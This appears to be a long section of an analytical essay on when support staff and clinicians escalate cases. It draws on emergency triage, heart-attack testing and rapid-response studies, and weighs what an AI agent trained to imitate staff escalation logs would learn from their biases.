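Triage in ordinary emergency departments shows both kinds of error on a much larger scale. A nurse assigns each arriving patient a priority from I, the most urgent, to V. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) compared these ratings with what happened next in 5,315,176 visits to 21 Californian hospitals. A visit counted as under-triaged if, for example, a patient rated III later needed a life-saving intervention. It counted as over-triaged if a patient rated II or III needed fewer than two kinds of test or treatment.

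By these definitions, nurses under-triaged 3.3% of visits and over-triaged 28.9%. The under-triage rate looks low because most patients were not critically ill. Nurses correctly identified only 66% of those who were. Some of the patients they missed had warning signs in their records. In nearly 12,000 under-triaged visits, the patient needed concentrated glucose for low blood sugar, and more than half of these patients were taking insulin or another diabetes drug that can cause it.

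Over-triage was almost nine times as common as under-triage. At the support desk's prices, a missed escalation costs an extra 180 and an unneeded one an extra 20, so the two kinds of error would cost about the same in total. But the definitions of both errors rely on hindsight, so they count some justified caution as over-triage.

The balance between over-triage and under-triage changes with the standard used to judge them. *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index* compared nurses' ratings in 96,071 Brazilian visits with physicians' later ratings. Its figures work out at roughly 8% over-triage and 9% under-triage.

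*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) found both errors in a decision closer to escalation. When a patient might be having a heart attack, an emergency doctor must decide whether to order a stress test or send the patient to a cardiologist for catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. Using data from 246,265 visits to one hospital, Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model to predict, from only the information available at the start of a visit, which tests would lead to treatment. They then applied the model to patients who were not in its training data.

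On average, testing cost $89,714 for each year of life it saved, which is good value by American standards. But among the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, only 1.1% of tests led to treatment, and each year of life saved cost $1.35 million. Doctors also left many high-risk patients untested. Among the riskiest 0.9% of untested patients, 8.3% had a serious heart problem or died within 30 days, although guidelines recommend considering a test when that risk reaches 2%.

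The mistakes followed a pattern similar to that in trauma triage. At the same predicted risk, doctors were 16 percentage points more likely to test a patient who complained of chest pain, the typical symptom of a heart attack. The model that fitted their decisions used 49 variables, while the one that fitted patients' actual risk used 224. Doctors weighed the facts they used fairly well, but missed many small signs that together help predict risk.

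### Signs that the data leave out

Some of these apparent mistakes may be sound decisions, because staff can notice things missing from the data, such as how a patient looks or the panic in a caller's voice.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer show that this objection is partly right. Taken at face value, their model implied that testing the high-risk patients whom doctors had not tested would have found ten times as many heart attacks as the actual tests did, which is implausible. When they added the heart tracings that doctors had already seen to the model, the predicted risk fell for every one of the highest-risk untested patients who had a tracing. Counting every disagreement with the model as a doctor's error would therefore have greatly exaggerated the number of misses.

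They avoided this by using the model only to find suspicious groups and then checking what happened to the patients. If doctors had skipped the tests because they knew the risk was low, few of these patients should have become seriously ill, but many did (8.3%).

Doctors might still have recognised the risk and judged the patients too frail for treatment. But a doctor who suspects a heart attack at all will order an ECG, even for a frail patient, so the researchers excluded everyone who had an ECG. Among the remaining high-risk patients, 4.3% still had a serious heart problem or died within 30 days, more than twice the guideline level.

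The last check used the fact that some triage shifts test more patients than others, and patients don't choose their shift. For the highest-risk fifth of patients, arriving during the shifts that tested most rather than least reduced deaths over the next year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third. Patients as a whole showed no significant benefit. This comparison can't show whether testing would help patients whom no shift would test, but it is good evidence that doctors missed people who needed a test.

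The other studies deal with hidden signs less fully. In a written case or a simulation, the researchers know everything the doctor can see, so hidden signs can't explain the errors. But people may behave differently at work. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study in which nurses were less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on paper. Sax and colleagues had clinicians review 200 visits, and the clinicians agreed with the computer's verdict on 96% of them. The disagreements involved matters such as pain and social problems, which electronic records capture poorly. Chart reviewers also can't see what the nurse noticed but didn't write down.

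### Why moving the threshold does not repair the record

If staff's only mistake is escalating too rarely, a company can train an agent on their log and then make it escalate more often. That doesn't work if staff also escalate the wrong cases. In the heart attack study, doctors on the shifts that tested least did fewer wasteful tests, testing 0.4% of the lowest-risk patients compared with 3.0% on the shifts that tested most. But they also tested only 5.8% of the highest-risk patients, compared with 32.3%. The testing rate was more than four-fifths lower for both groups of patients.

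A new threshold can achieve little at the support desk with 10,000 tickets. Its staff escalated 60% of the tickets that needed a specialist and 10% of the others. If they form impressions as the trauma study assumes, their average impressions of the two groups differ by about 1.53 standard deviations. The table shows what happens if the desk changes only the threshold.

| Cut-off | Needed escalations made | Unneeded escalations | Missed escalations | Cost |
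|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 456 | 450 | 544 | 127,000 |
| As in the log | 600 | 900 | 400 | 110,000 |
| Best possible | 778 | 1,993 | 222 | 100,000 |
| Lower still | 900 | 3,600 | 100 | 110,000 |

Even the best cut-off saves only about 10,000 of the avoidable 90,000, and it nearly doubles the specialists' work. If the staff could tell the two groups apart twice as well, the lowest cost would be about 42,500, with the same 1,500 escalations as before. The desk mainly needs to escalate different tickets, and changing the cut-off won't show staff which ones.

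### Plotting escalation against predicted risk

A company can check its own log for these errors by plotting how often staff escalate at each level of risk. It needs a model that predicts how likely the first-line worker is to get a ticket wrong, using only what the worker could see. The best training labels are reviewers' verdicts on a random sample of both escalated and unescalated tickets.

Some convenient measures of risk would make the plot misleading. A model trained to predict the escalation flag would produce a rising curve whether or not the staff judged risk well. Time to resolution would also push the curve upward, because escalation itself makes tickets take longer. Complaints would bias the curve the other way. If staff always escalate a dangerous type of ticket and the specialists resolve it, customers rarely complain and the type looks safe.

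The company should also remove tickets that staff had to escalate because of a written rule or a lack of authority, since those escalations don't reflect judgement. It can then predict the risk of tickets held out from training, sort them into ten equal groups by predicted risk, and plot the share that staff escalated in each group. With 500 tickets in a group and an escalation rate of 15%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so a clear slope will be visible.

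Mullainathan and Obermeyer report the figures for such a curve. Their five risk levels each contain a fifth of the tested patients.

| Predicted risk | Share of tests that led to treatment | Share of patients tested |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Second | 3.6% | 1.7% |
| Third | 7.0% | 4.7% |
| Fourth | 16.8% | 8.8% |
| Highest | 42.9% | 38.3% |

The rising curve shows that doctors respond to risk, but they left more than 60% of the highest-risk patients untested. They tested 1.2% of the lowest-risk patients, and those tests made up a fifth of the total because so many patients are at low risk.

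A flat curve means either that the staff don't respond to risk or that the model can't predict it. To find out which, the company can check whether workers' actual error rate rises from group to group in reviewed tickets held out of training. If it does, the model can predict risk and the staff aren't responding to it.

An uneven curve can point to particular kinds of ticket. A bump at low risk may come from tickets with a word that alarms staff, such as "lawyer", and a dip at high risk from tickets that look routine. Either could also reflect information that was available to staff but not to the model, so reviewers should read a random sample of those tickets before anyone relabels them.

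If workers receive similar tickets, a separate curve for each worker can show whether one has a different threshold or poorer judgement. If two curves are equally steep but one starts to rise at a lower risk, that worker is readier to escalate. A worker with a flatter curve is worse at telling which tickets need a specialist, and changing the threshold won't fix that.

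## How fear of blame, rank and workload change the records

Even a worker who isn't overconfident and hasn't misread the case can make the wrong choice about escalating a ticket, because what is best for the worker may not be best for the company. A clerk who doubts an answer may send it anyway because the specialist on duty was rude last time. Another clerk who knows the answer may pass the ticket on because nobody gets into trouble for asking. The log would show the first ticket as one that needed no specialist and the second as one that did.

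### What the worker stands to lose

The threshold in the cost rule depends on what errors and reviews cost the company. Suppose a worker thinks only of their own position. Let b be what the worker suffers for keeping a ticket and getting it wrong, and k what they suffer for escalating a ticket they could have handled. With a chance p of being right, keeping the ticket costs the worker (1 − p) × b on average, and escalating it costs p × k. The worker therefore escalates when

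p < b/(b + k).

If an error is nine times as painful as a needless escalation, this threshold is 0.9, the same as the support desk's, so the worker's interests match the company's. If specialists start to criticise needless escalations twice as harshly, the worker's threshold drops to about 0.82. The worker then keeps a ticket with an 85% chance of success, although the company would want it reviewed.

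If managers instead double the penalty for errors, the threshold rises to about 0.95. The worker then escalates a ticket with a 93% chance of success, even though handling it alone would cost the company only 14 on average, less than the review.

Most people also care about the customer, so real thresholds probably move less than this. Still, a company that knows its staff are afraid can't tell from that alone whether they escalated too often or too rarely. That depends on whether they worry more about the specialist's reaction or about the consequences of an error.

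### Fear of criticism for calling

Hospital research has mostly looked at the first worry. *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate* (O'Neill, Clyne and colleagues, 2021) combined 18 interview and observation studies of 599 ward staff in seven countries. In seven of the studies, staff said that fear of being reprimanded by the rapid response team or looking stupid in front of colleagues kept them from calling the team. In eight studies, the team had reacted badly to earlier calls or had not come at all. One nurse said that after colleagues get "attitude" from the team, "they don't want to call again".

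Archer, Rashidi and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Perceptions of Their Non‐Technical Skills*, found fear of retribution in nine of 24 studies, many of them more recent. A nurse in Singapore wanted someone senior to "back me up when the doctor scolds me". The two reviews are not independent, because at least two of the studies reporting fear appear in both.

Some of this fear comes from experience. *Attitudes and barriers to a Medical Emergency Team system* (Azzopardi, Kinney and Moulden, 2011) surveyed staff at an Australian children's hospital, where almost a quarter of the nurses reported that members of the medical emergency team had reacted negatively to a call. Danish nurses in *Barriers and facilitating factors related to use of early warning score* said they had to negotiate before the team would come. Many had stopped calling on their own initiative and treated the team as a last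 resort.

Fear of criticism looks less common in surveys that count individual staff. *Factors affecting attitudes and barriers to a medical emergency team* (Radeschi, Urso and colleagues, 2015) reports answers from 1,812 nurses and doctors at ten Italian hospitals. Only 12% were reluctant to call the team because they might be criticised for calling inappropriately, and 5% because others might think they had cared for the patient badly. In a Canadian survey that Difonzo cites, 15.4% of nurses reported fear of criticism.

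The two kinds of evidence measure different things. An interview study counts towards the total if fear comes up as a theme, even if most interviewees were not afraid. A questionnaire counts the people who report fear, but some may not admit to it or may not recognise it as their reason for waiting. If the Italian figure is roughly right, fear of criticism can explain only part of a large miss rate. If 12% of the support desk's staff were so afraid that they never escalated anything, and they handled 12% of the tickets, they would account for about 120 of the desk's 400 missed escalations.

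A company should be able to detect fear of a particular specialist by comparing how often staff escalate similar tickets when different specialists are on duty. The rota usually determines who is on duty, whatever tickets come in, so if staff escalate 15% of billing disputes on most days but 8% when one specialist is working, the specialist is the likely reason.

A company can also look at what a worker does after a specialist sends a ticket back as unnecessary. If the worker then escalates less, the cause could be fear or learning. A worker who has learned will keep more tickets of the rejected kind instead of escalating them, whichever specialist is on duty, while a frightened worker will also keep unrelated tickets, especially on that specialist's shifts. The comparison should include colleagues who had been escalating just as often but got no rejection, because rejections tend to follow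 an unusually busy run of escalations, and the rate would have fallen afterwards in any case.

### Escalating for protection

A defensive referral is a case that a worker passes on mainly to avoid blame. Suppose a clerk is confident about a refund rule but remembers that a colleague was warned for misapplying it. If a specialist confirms the clerk's answer, the clerk is safe even if it turns out to be wrong, and the 20 for the review comes out of someone else's budget.

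O'Neill and colleagues' review contains some signs of this motive. In three of the studies it covers, junior staff described telling a senior colleague that a patient was getting worse, seeing the senior do nothing, and then taking the blame when the patient collapsed. Nursing assistants in Singapore wanted the chart to show that they had reported the problem, so that "we're safe and we don't get into trouble". In Ireland, a junior doctor complained that some nurses used the warning score to call a doctor and then "wash their hands" of the patient.

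This evidence is much thinner than the evidence of suppression, partly because O'Neill and colleagues were looking for reasons why staff fail to escalate. The accusation that nurses call to pass on responsibility also comes from the people who receive the calls, who are no more neutral than the callers about whether a call was needed. The nurses may have been following a protocol that required them to call. In the Canadian survey, only 2.2% of 275 nurses thought that staff overused the team.

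Some protective escalations are easy to recognise because the worker copies in a specialist "for information", asks no question and carries on handling the ticket. These messages serve more as proof that the specialist was told than as requests for help. A company should remove them before it counts escalations, but other protective escalations look exactly like real requests.

An incident can suddenly make people more likely to escalate to protect themselves from blame. After a child's death has been in the news, a teacher may refer a family they would previously have just kept an eye on. After the ruling in Moffatt's case, an airline employee might well have started passing on every question about bereavement fares. Both would be escalating more because the penalty for an error had risen, even though the cases were no harder than before.

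But an incident can also teach staff about a danger they had underestimated, and then the extra escalations are an improvement. We can tell whether this happened by looking at what the extra escalations contained. Suppose the support desk handles 10,000 tickets before an incident and 10,000 similar ones after it, and specialists note for each escalated ticket whether the first-line worker would have got it wrong.

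| | Escalated | Worker would have been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | 1,500 | 600 |
| After, if staff became defensive | 2,500 | 680 |
| After, if staff learned something | 2,500 | 750 |

In the defensive case, the extra 1,000 reviews cost 20,000 and prevented 80 errors worth 16,000, so the desk lost 4,000. In the other case, they prevented 150 errors worth 30,000, so the desk gained 10,000. Under the cost rule, the extra reviews pay for themselves if at least 10% of them catch an error.

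This calculation uses only verdicts on escalated tickets, so it doesn't matter that nobody checks the tickets staff keep. It requires the two sets of tickets to be alike, but an incident that makes the news may bring in more customers with difficult versions of the same question. The figure of 80 prevented errors is also less precise than it looks in the table. With counts of this size, chance alone could move it to anywhere between about 10 and 150. The desk could be sure that the extra escalations were much less useful than the earlier ones, 40% of which caught an error, but it could not be sure that the extra ones lost money.

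The specialists' verdicts can be biased too. A specialist who resents the extra work may call a ticket needless because the answer looks obvious to an expert. A second specialist could judge some of the tickets without being told whether they came before or after the incident, which would reveal this bias.

### Deferring to a senior colleague

Far more ward staff hold back from calling the rapid response team directly because of rank than because they fear criticism. In the Italian survey, 62% of nurses would call the doctor covering the ward before calling the team. The Canadian figure was 75.9%, and Difonzo reports 72% for an earlier Australian survey. Radeschi and colleagues consider this habit the main barrier to calling the team.

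Training seems to weaken the habit of calling the doctor first. Italian nurses who had taken a one-day course about the team had 0.6 times the odds of calling the doctor first, after adjustment for seniority, type of ward and experience with the team. That is very roughly 58% of trained nurses and 70% of the others. The nurses who took the course may have differed in other ways, so the course may not explain the whole gap. It made no significant difference to whether nurses waited when a patient met the criteria but didn't look ill.

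Calling the doctor first can be the right decision, because the doctor may know that low blood pressure is normal for this patient or that treatment is already under way. On a support desk, a supervisor may remember that the company settled the same dispute last month. Radeschi and colleagues say that informing the doctor is appropriate in itself, and that the danger is delay.

Consulting the supervisor first makes sense only if the supervisor can settle enough tickets. Suppose a supervisor's check costs 5 and correctly settles 40% of tickets. The other 60% still need a specialist's review costing 20, so the average cost is 5 + 0.6 × 20 = 17, compared with 20 for sending every ticket straight to a specialist. The saving disappears if the check also delays the remaining tickets and each delay costs more than 5. The harm from a delay depends on the ticket. A refund that arrives a day late may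 do almost no harm, but a patient who can't breathe may die if help is delayed by an hour.

Deference is harder to defend when the senior person has no information that the junior lacks. In *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* (Sydor, Bould and Naik, 2013), anaesthesia trainees faced a simulated emergency in which a senior anaesthetist, played by an actor, told them to give blood to a Jehovah's Witness who had explicitly refused it. The trainees knew about the refusal, but most obeyed, even in teams that the researchers had set up to be less hierarchical. Final-year trainees challenged the order more effectively than second-year trainees. Disobeying a direct order is harder than asking a specialist for a second opinion, so the compliance rate can't be applied to a support desk.

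People also hesitate to tell a superior about problems in their own work. *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (Smith, Keil and Depledge, 2001) reports an experiment on software projects that varied how much damage would follow if nobody reported the bad news and how much wrongdoing was involved. Its model explained a significant part of people's reluctance to report, with some differences between telling someone inside the organisation and an outsider. A near-exact replication supported the main findings but reversed one of them. In the replication, people who felt more responsible for reporting were more reluctant to tell someone in their own chain of command.

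In Entrepreneur's *Yes Men*, researchers summarise 14 of their own studies and give the example of Providian Trust. Its chief executive had authorised a $22 million computer upgrade, and employees assured him it was going well when it wasn't. Fixing the problems cost the company $36 million.

A support worker who has already sent a customer two wrong replies is in a similar position, because escalating the ticket would show the specialist both replies. Shift changes offer a way to measure this, because some open tickets pass to a colleague who had no part in the earlier replies. If workers escalate inherited tickets more often than equally old and difficult tickets that they began themselves, embarrassment is one likely reason. Another is that the new worker knows less about the ticket and is less likely to get it right. Reviewing the tickets that the original and new workers kept can separate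 the two explanations. If the original workers were too embarrassed to escalate, they should have kept more tickets that they then got wrong.

Rank can also hide who made the decision. Suppose a clerk asks a supervisor whether to escalate a ticket, and the supervisor says to deal with it. The log shows that the clerk kept the ticket, although the clerk wanted help. The same happened on the Danish wards, where a call to the team was always a joint decision between nurses and doctors. Chat messages between the clerk and supervisor may show what the clerk wanted, if the company has kept them.

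A supervisor's influence should be visible when the same workers handle similar tickets under different supervisors. Suppose staff escalate 18% of tickets under one supervisor and 12% under another. With 2,500 tickets each, the margin of error on the difference is about 2 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Chance could explain the difference if there were only 250 tickets each, because the margin would be about 6 points. The comparison doesn't show which supervisor is right. The second may discourage needless escalations, or may know the answers and settle the tickets without an escalation being recorded. Estimating the cost of the extra escalations in the same way as after an incident, including the supervisors' time, would show which rate costs the company less.

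### Busy workers and busy specialists

Workload can raise or lower the escalation rate, depending on whether escalating saves the worker time. The clearest evidence comes from a British maternity unit, where midwives handle ordinary births and refer difficult ones to doctors. *Gatekeepers at Work* (Freeman, Savva and Scholtes, 2016) analysed 16,355 births there over five years. The unit aimed for one mother per midwife, and the study compared quiet periods, when the ratio was 0.39, with busy ones, when it was 1.90.

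In the busy periods, midwives sent more patients to one kind of specialist and fewer to another. Mothers induced with drugs were 14.2% more likely to have a delivery led by a doctor, with instruments or by emergency caesarean, which added about £61 to the average cost of an induced birth. Mothers whose labour had started naturally were 28.8% less likely to have an epidural, a pain-relief injection that only an anaesthetist can give.

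The midwives' time plausibly explains the difference. A doctor who takes over a delivery also takes over much of the work, whereas after an epidural the midwife must stay with the mother continuously for at least half an hour. On a support desk, a transfer that takes one click should become more common when the queue is long, while one that requires a full written summary should become rarer. If a company changed its transfer form halfway through a five-year log, the effect of workload may have changed direction at that point.

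Comparing busy and quiet periods is fair only if the cases are similar. Freeman and colleagues grouped mothers by how labour began, which was settled before the mothers reached the unit and so couldn't depend on how busy its midwives were. They then adjusted for other clinical differences and used statistical methods meant to account for patients not receiving treatments at random. The midwives were on fixed salaries, which rules out a direct financial motive.

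Even so, the higher referral rate in busy periods isn't necessarily wrong. Freeman and colleagues read their results as consistent with doctors treating some patients unnecessarily, but a mother who gets less of a midwife's attention may develop problems that need a doctor. Midwives may also have kept some births in quiet periods that they should have referred.

By contrast, staff escalate fewer cases when the specialists are busy. In six of the studies in O'Neill and colleagues' review, staff hesitated to call because they thought the team was too busy. Freeman and colleagues cite research showing that emergency patients are less likely to get an intensive care bed when the unit is fuller, and that patients sent elsewhere for this reason are more likely to need a costly readmission.

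On many support desks, the first-line and specialist queues grow at the same time. A longer first-line queue gives workers a reason to escalate more tickets, while a longer specialist queue gives them a reason to escalate fewer, so the overall escalation rate may hardly change. A company that plots this rate against the total number of open tickets could wrongly conclude that workload has no effect. It should instead count how many tickets were waiting in each queue when the worker made the decision.

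Congestion can also make decisions less accurate. In *Gatekeeping under Congestion*, Freeman, Robinson and Scholtes (2020) analysed more than 350,000 visits to an emergency department, where doctors decide whether to admit patients or send them home. The doctors made more errors when the department was congested. If a tired clerk keeps ten more tickets that need a specialist and escalates ten more that don't, the escalation rate stays the same, so the problem can be found only by checking whether each ticket should have been escalated.

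### When a queue is a good reason to wait

Clerks are often right to keep a ticket because specialists are busy. If a long queue raises the cost of a review from 20 to 40, because other customers wait longer, the threshold drops from 0.9 to 0.8. A clerk with an 85% chance of being right should then escalate the ticket on a quiet day and keep it on a busy one. Unless the log includes the queue length, these two correct decisions look contradictory.

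By contrast, the clerk's own queue can be a sound reason to escalate. A clerk might need an hour for a ticket that a specialist could finish in ten minutes. If other customers are waiting for the clerk, the time saved may justify the specialist's review, even if the clerk would eventually have got the ticket right.

These arguments don't hold when an error is expensive enough. With an error cost of 5,000, doubling the review cost from 20 to 40 lowers the threshold only from 0.996 to 0.992. A long queue should therefore have almost no effect on whether a clerk escalates a possible account theft. If the log shows clerks keeping such tickets on busy days, the company should treat those decisions as probable mistakes.

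The worker's belief about the queue must also be right. The ward staff O'Neill and colleagues describe reacted to how busy the team seemed, sometimes because its members had talked about their workload. A clerk may hold back for the same reason even when specialists are free. A company can check this by comparing escalation rates with the number of specialists who were actually free. If clerks escalate less during the month-end rush even on days when specialists have spare time, they are reacting to how busy they assume the specialists are.

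### Pressures that arrive together

A company can use timestamps to work out how long the queue was at any moment, by counting the tickets that customers had opened and staff had not yet closed. The public log of 24,918 IT incidents contains enough data to do this. It doesn't show who was supervising, which would have to come from the staff rota. Old rotas are easy to lose, so a company that plans to use its log should look for them early.

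The harder problem is that pressures overlap. Night shifts may have fewer supervisors, fewer specialists and stranger tickets all at once. Suppose staff escalate similar tickets at these rates:

| | Short queue | Long queue |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor A | 18% | 13% |
| Supervisor B | 12% | 7% |

At either queue length, staff escalate 6 percentage points more often under supervisor A than under supervisor B. But suppose A works mostly mornings, when 80% of tickets arrive during a short queue, and B works evenings, when only 20% do. The overall escalation rates are then 17% under A and 8% under B, and the difference in queue length accounts for a third of the 9-point gap. If B never worked a quiet shift, the company couldn't use the log to separate the supervisor's effect from the queue's. It would have to swap the supervisors' shifts for a few weeks and compare again.

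## What a model learns when it imitates the records

Staff make wrong escalation decisions for reasons such as overconfidence, fear of a specialist and lack of time. A model that imitates their recorded decisions copies some of these mistakes and averages out others.

### The training objective

During training, the model reads each ticket as the worker saw it and outputs a number s between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that staff would escalate the ticket. The training program applies a penalty of −ln(s) if staff did escalate it and −ln(1 − s) if they didn't, then adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty. Suppose staff escalated 60 of 100 nearly identical tickets. Estimating 0.9 for each gives an average penalty of 0.98, while estimating 0.6 gives 0.67, the lowest possible. The model therefore learns to output the share of similar tickets that staff escalated. A language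 model trained on support transcripts also learns this share, but as the probability of one of many actions it could take next.

This procedure does not favour needed escalations over unneeded ones. Imitation requires no assumption that the people chose well, as Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of ways to infer people's aims from their choices.

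The company still has to decide how the agent uses the estimate. If the agent escalates at random with probability s, it will escalate about 60 of the 100 similar tickets and repeat the staff's inconsistency. If it escalates whenever s is above 0.5, it will escalate all 100.

### Noise and shared mistakes

The staff in the 10,000-ticket example escalated 60% of the 1,000 tickets that needed it and 10% of the other 9,000, but two very different support desks could produce those same rates.

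At a noisy desk, decisions vary with the clerk's mood and tiredness, so every clerk has a 60% chance of escalating any ticket that needs it and a 10% chance of escalating any other. A model trained on this log would learn to estimate the chance of escalation as 0.6 for the first group and 0.1 for the second. If it escalated whenever its estimate was above 0.5, it would escalate exactly the 1,000 tickets that need it, at a cost of 20,000, compared with 110,000 for the staff.

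If all the clerks at a desk make the same mistakes, they correctly escalate the same 600 tickets and miss the same 400 that also need escalating, perhaps tax disputes that look like billing questions. They also escalate the same 900 harmless tickets because these mention a lawyer. The model would learn estimates near 1 for the 1,500 tickets they escalate and near 0 for the rest. It would repeat every mistake, at a cost of 110,000, and changing the cut-off would not separate the 400 missed tickets from the 8,100 that staff handled correctly.

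Most desks are probably somewhere in between. A company can estimate where its own desk falls by giving two clerks the same tickets separately. Clerks at the noisy desk would disagree on about 21% of tickets, while clerks with only shared mistakes would never disagree.

Even at the noisy desk, a cut-off of 0.5 isn't always right. If clerks were more reluctant and escalated only 40% of the tickets that needed it, a model with a cut-off of 0.5 would escalate nothing and cost 200,000, though a cut-off of 0.25 would still be perfect. Choosing the cut-off requires some independent evidence about which tickets needed a specialist.

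If the training data include the names of the clerk and the specialist on duty, the model can learn that one clerk avoids one specialist, and copy that habit. Without the names, it learns the average escalation rate across clerks and shifts, so one clerk's habit has less effect. But that average will still be too low if most of the clerks are afraid to escalate.

### Models that beat the people they copy

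A model of a person's judgements can be more accurate than the person. In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used ratings by 29 clinical psychologists, who had judged from personality test scores how psychotic each of 861 psychiatric patients was. Each patient already had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of 11 test scores that best predicted the psychologist's own ratings, without using the diagnoses. For 25 of the 29, the weighted sum matched the diagnoses better than the psychologist had. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% of the models were still more accurate than the psychologists they were based on.

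The improvement was small, however. The average correlation with the diagnoses rose from 0.28 to 0.31, while a simple formula that researchers had based on actual diagnoses reached 0.44.

Goldberg's analysis shows where the improvement comes from. The model's correlation with the truth exceeds the person's by

G × R_e × (1 − R_s) − C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²).

The first term is what the model gains by being consistent. R_s measures how well a weighted sum predicts the person's ratings, R_e measures how well the best weighted sum predicts the truth, and G measures how closely the two sums agree. C measures any valid insight that a weighted sum can't express, and the second term is what the model loses by leaving it out. For the typical psychologist, the gain was about 0.07 and the loss about 0.05.

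Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better still, with a correlation of 0.35. A model of that average did slightly worse, at 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. Goldberg also quotes a warning from Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception, a model of them will reproduce it.

*General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (Camerer, 1981) concluded that a model fitted to a person's past judgements will improve on them slightly under almost any realistic conditions, even where nobody knows the right answers. This is encouraging for a support desk with no reviewed tickets, but the result is about models that compute a weighted sum of the inputs. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) reported that even sums with random weights beat human judges, as long as each weight had the right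 sign. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the simplicity of the formula rather than from anything the model learned from the judge. A language model can fit far more complicated patterns, so it may capture more of both the staff's insight and their quirks.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used a more flexible model, trained on New York City bail records to predict which defendants judges would release. The model's ranking of defendants led to better release decisions than the judges' own, even though the judges could see the defendants in court and the model had only the files. The researchers concluded that judges departed from their usual pattern mostly because of noise, not useful information. They also had to work around selective labels, because the records contain outcomes only for defendants who were released.

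Consistency doesn't remove every error. Rambachan (2024) estimated in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes about defendants' risk. A perfect model of one of those judges would make the same mistakes.

So imitation can beat the staff if their judgement is roughly right on average, their errors are mostly inconsistent, and they don't rely much on useful information missing from the records. The heart attack study suggests that errors are often consistent, since the hospital's doctors as a group gave too much weight to chest pain.

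### Why behaviour alone does not reveal bias

A strange decision can come from a mistaken belief or from an unusual aim, which makes it hard for a company to work out its staff's shared bias from the log and subtract it.

A clerk might escalate only when the true chance of getting a ticket right is below 75%, although the company's threshold is 90%. The clerk may be overestimating that chance by 15 percentage points on every ticket. Or the clerk may estimate it accurately but believe that a review really costs 50 instead of 20, because specialists are overloaded and other customers have to wait. That cost also gives a threshold of 75%, since 1 − 50/200 = 0.75. Both explanations predict the same decision on every ticket, so we can't tell which is true from a log of decisions, however long it is.

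The agent's best decision depends on which explanation is right. On a ticket with an 80% chance of success, going on alone costs 40 on average. If the clerk was overconfident, escalating costs 20, so the agent should escalate. If the clerk was right about the specialists' time, escalating costs 50, so the agent should keep the ticket.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this. It describes behaviour as the product of a person's aims and a "planner", the process that turns those aims into actions, errors included. For any behaviour and any aims, some planner would produce that behaviour from those aims. This holds even if an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

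Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, doesn't help here. One of the simplest explanations is that the clerk wants to do exactly what the clerk does, in which case there is no bias to remove. Another, about as simple as the sensible explanation, is that the clerk wants to cost the company as much as possible and is very bad at it. To rule these out, an observer needs assumptions about people's aims or errors that can't be derived from their behaviour.

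### Assumptions and extra data that help

People often make such assumptions about each other, and fairly modest ones may be enough. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested two such assumptions on simulated agents that moved around a grid to collect rewards. The agents had biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness. The researchers trained a neural network to model how the agents planned, used it to infer the agents' goals, and then measured how much reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred goals.

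The planner earned 89.5% of the maximum on average when the network was first trained on tasks where the agents' aims were known, 86.4% when the network instead started from the assumption that the agents were nearly rational, and 2.6% with neither form of help. Treating the agents as perfectly rational gave 67.0%, and treating them as rational apart from random slips gave 79.7%.

But the averages include a weak result for overconfidence, the bias that matters most here. For overconfident agents that didn't also act randomly, assuming rationality gave 87.5%, more than either learned method (82.1% and 86.7%). Shah and colleagues found that the losses from the network's imprecise planning often outweighed the gains from knowing the bias. They didn't test the methods on real people.

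Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players. Because players clearly want to win the game they are serving in, researchers could infer what they believed about each type of serve. A support desk could make its clerks' aims clear too, with an exercise on old tickets whose right answers it knows. It could deduct 200 points for each error and 20 for each escalation, and give a prize for the best score. If a clerk then keeps a type of ticket that they get right only 80% of the time, they are probably overconfident. The results would be misleading if clerks behaved differently when nobody could blame them for an error, but that difference would also be informative.

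*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, the closest match to escalation. If the company knows the true chance of success on each ticket, it can find the point at which a worker switches from escalating to continuing alone. That point shows how the worker weighs errors against reviews. Close decisions are the most informative because almost everyone handles obvious tickets the same way. For a perfectly consistent worker, halving the uncertainty about the switching point takes about twice as many decisions.

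The method also works for some imperfect workers, such as those who ignore part of the information but make the best use of the rest. It doesn't work for the overconfident clerk, because it would find the switching point at 75% and conclude that the clerk values a review at 50.

These methods all require data that ordinary logs don't contain. If a company learns the true chance of success on each ticket, it can apply the cost rule directly, without estimating the clerks' bias.

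### People and AI agents find different tickets hard

Whether a ticket needs a specialist depends on who would otherwise handle it, unlike a patient's correct diagnosis in Goldberg's study, which was the same whoever judged it. Staff records show which tickets were too hard for staff, but an AI agent may find different tickets too hard.

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) compared people with 18 models on questions written to make models fail. People did worst on mathematics and reasoning, at 76% to 77%, and best on questions about images, at 84%. The order was reversed for the models, which scored 98% on mathematics and 83% on images. People found logical deduction especially hard, while models had more trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures. The people and the models answered different sets of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable.

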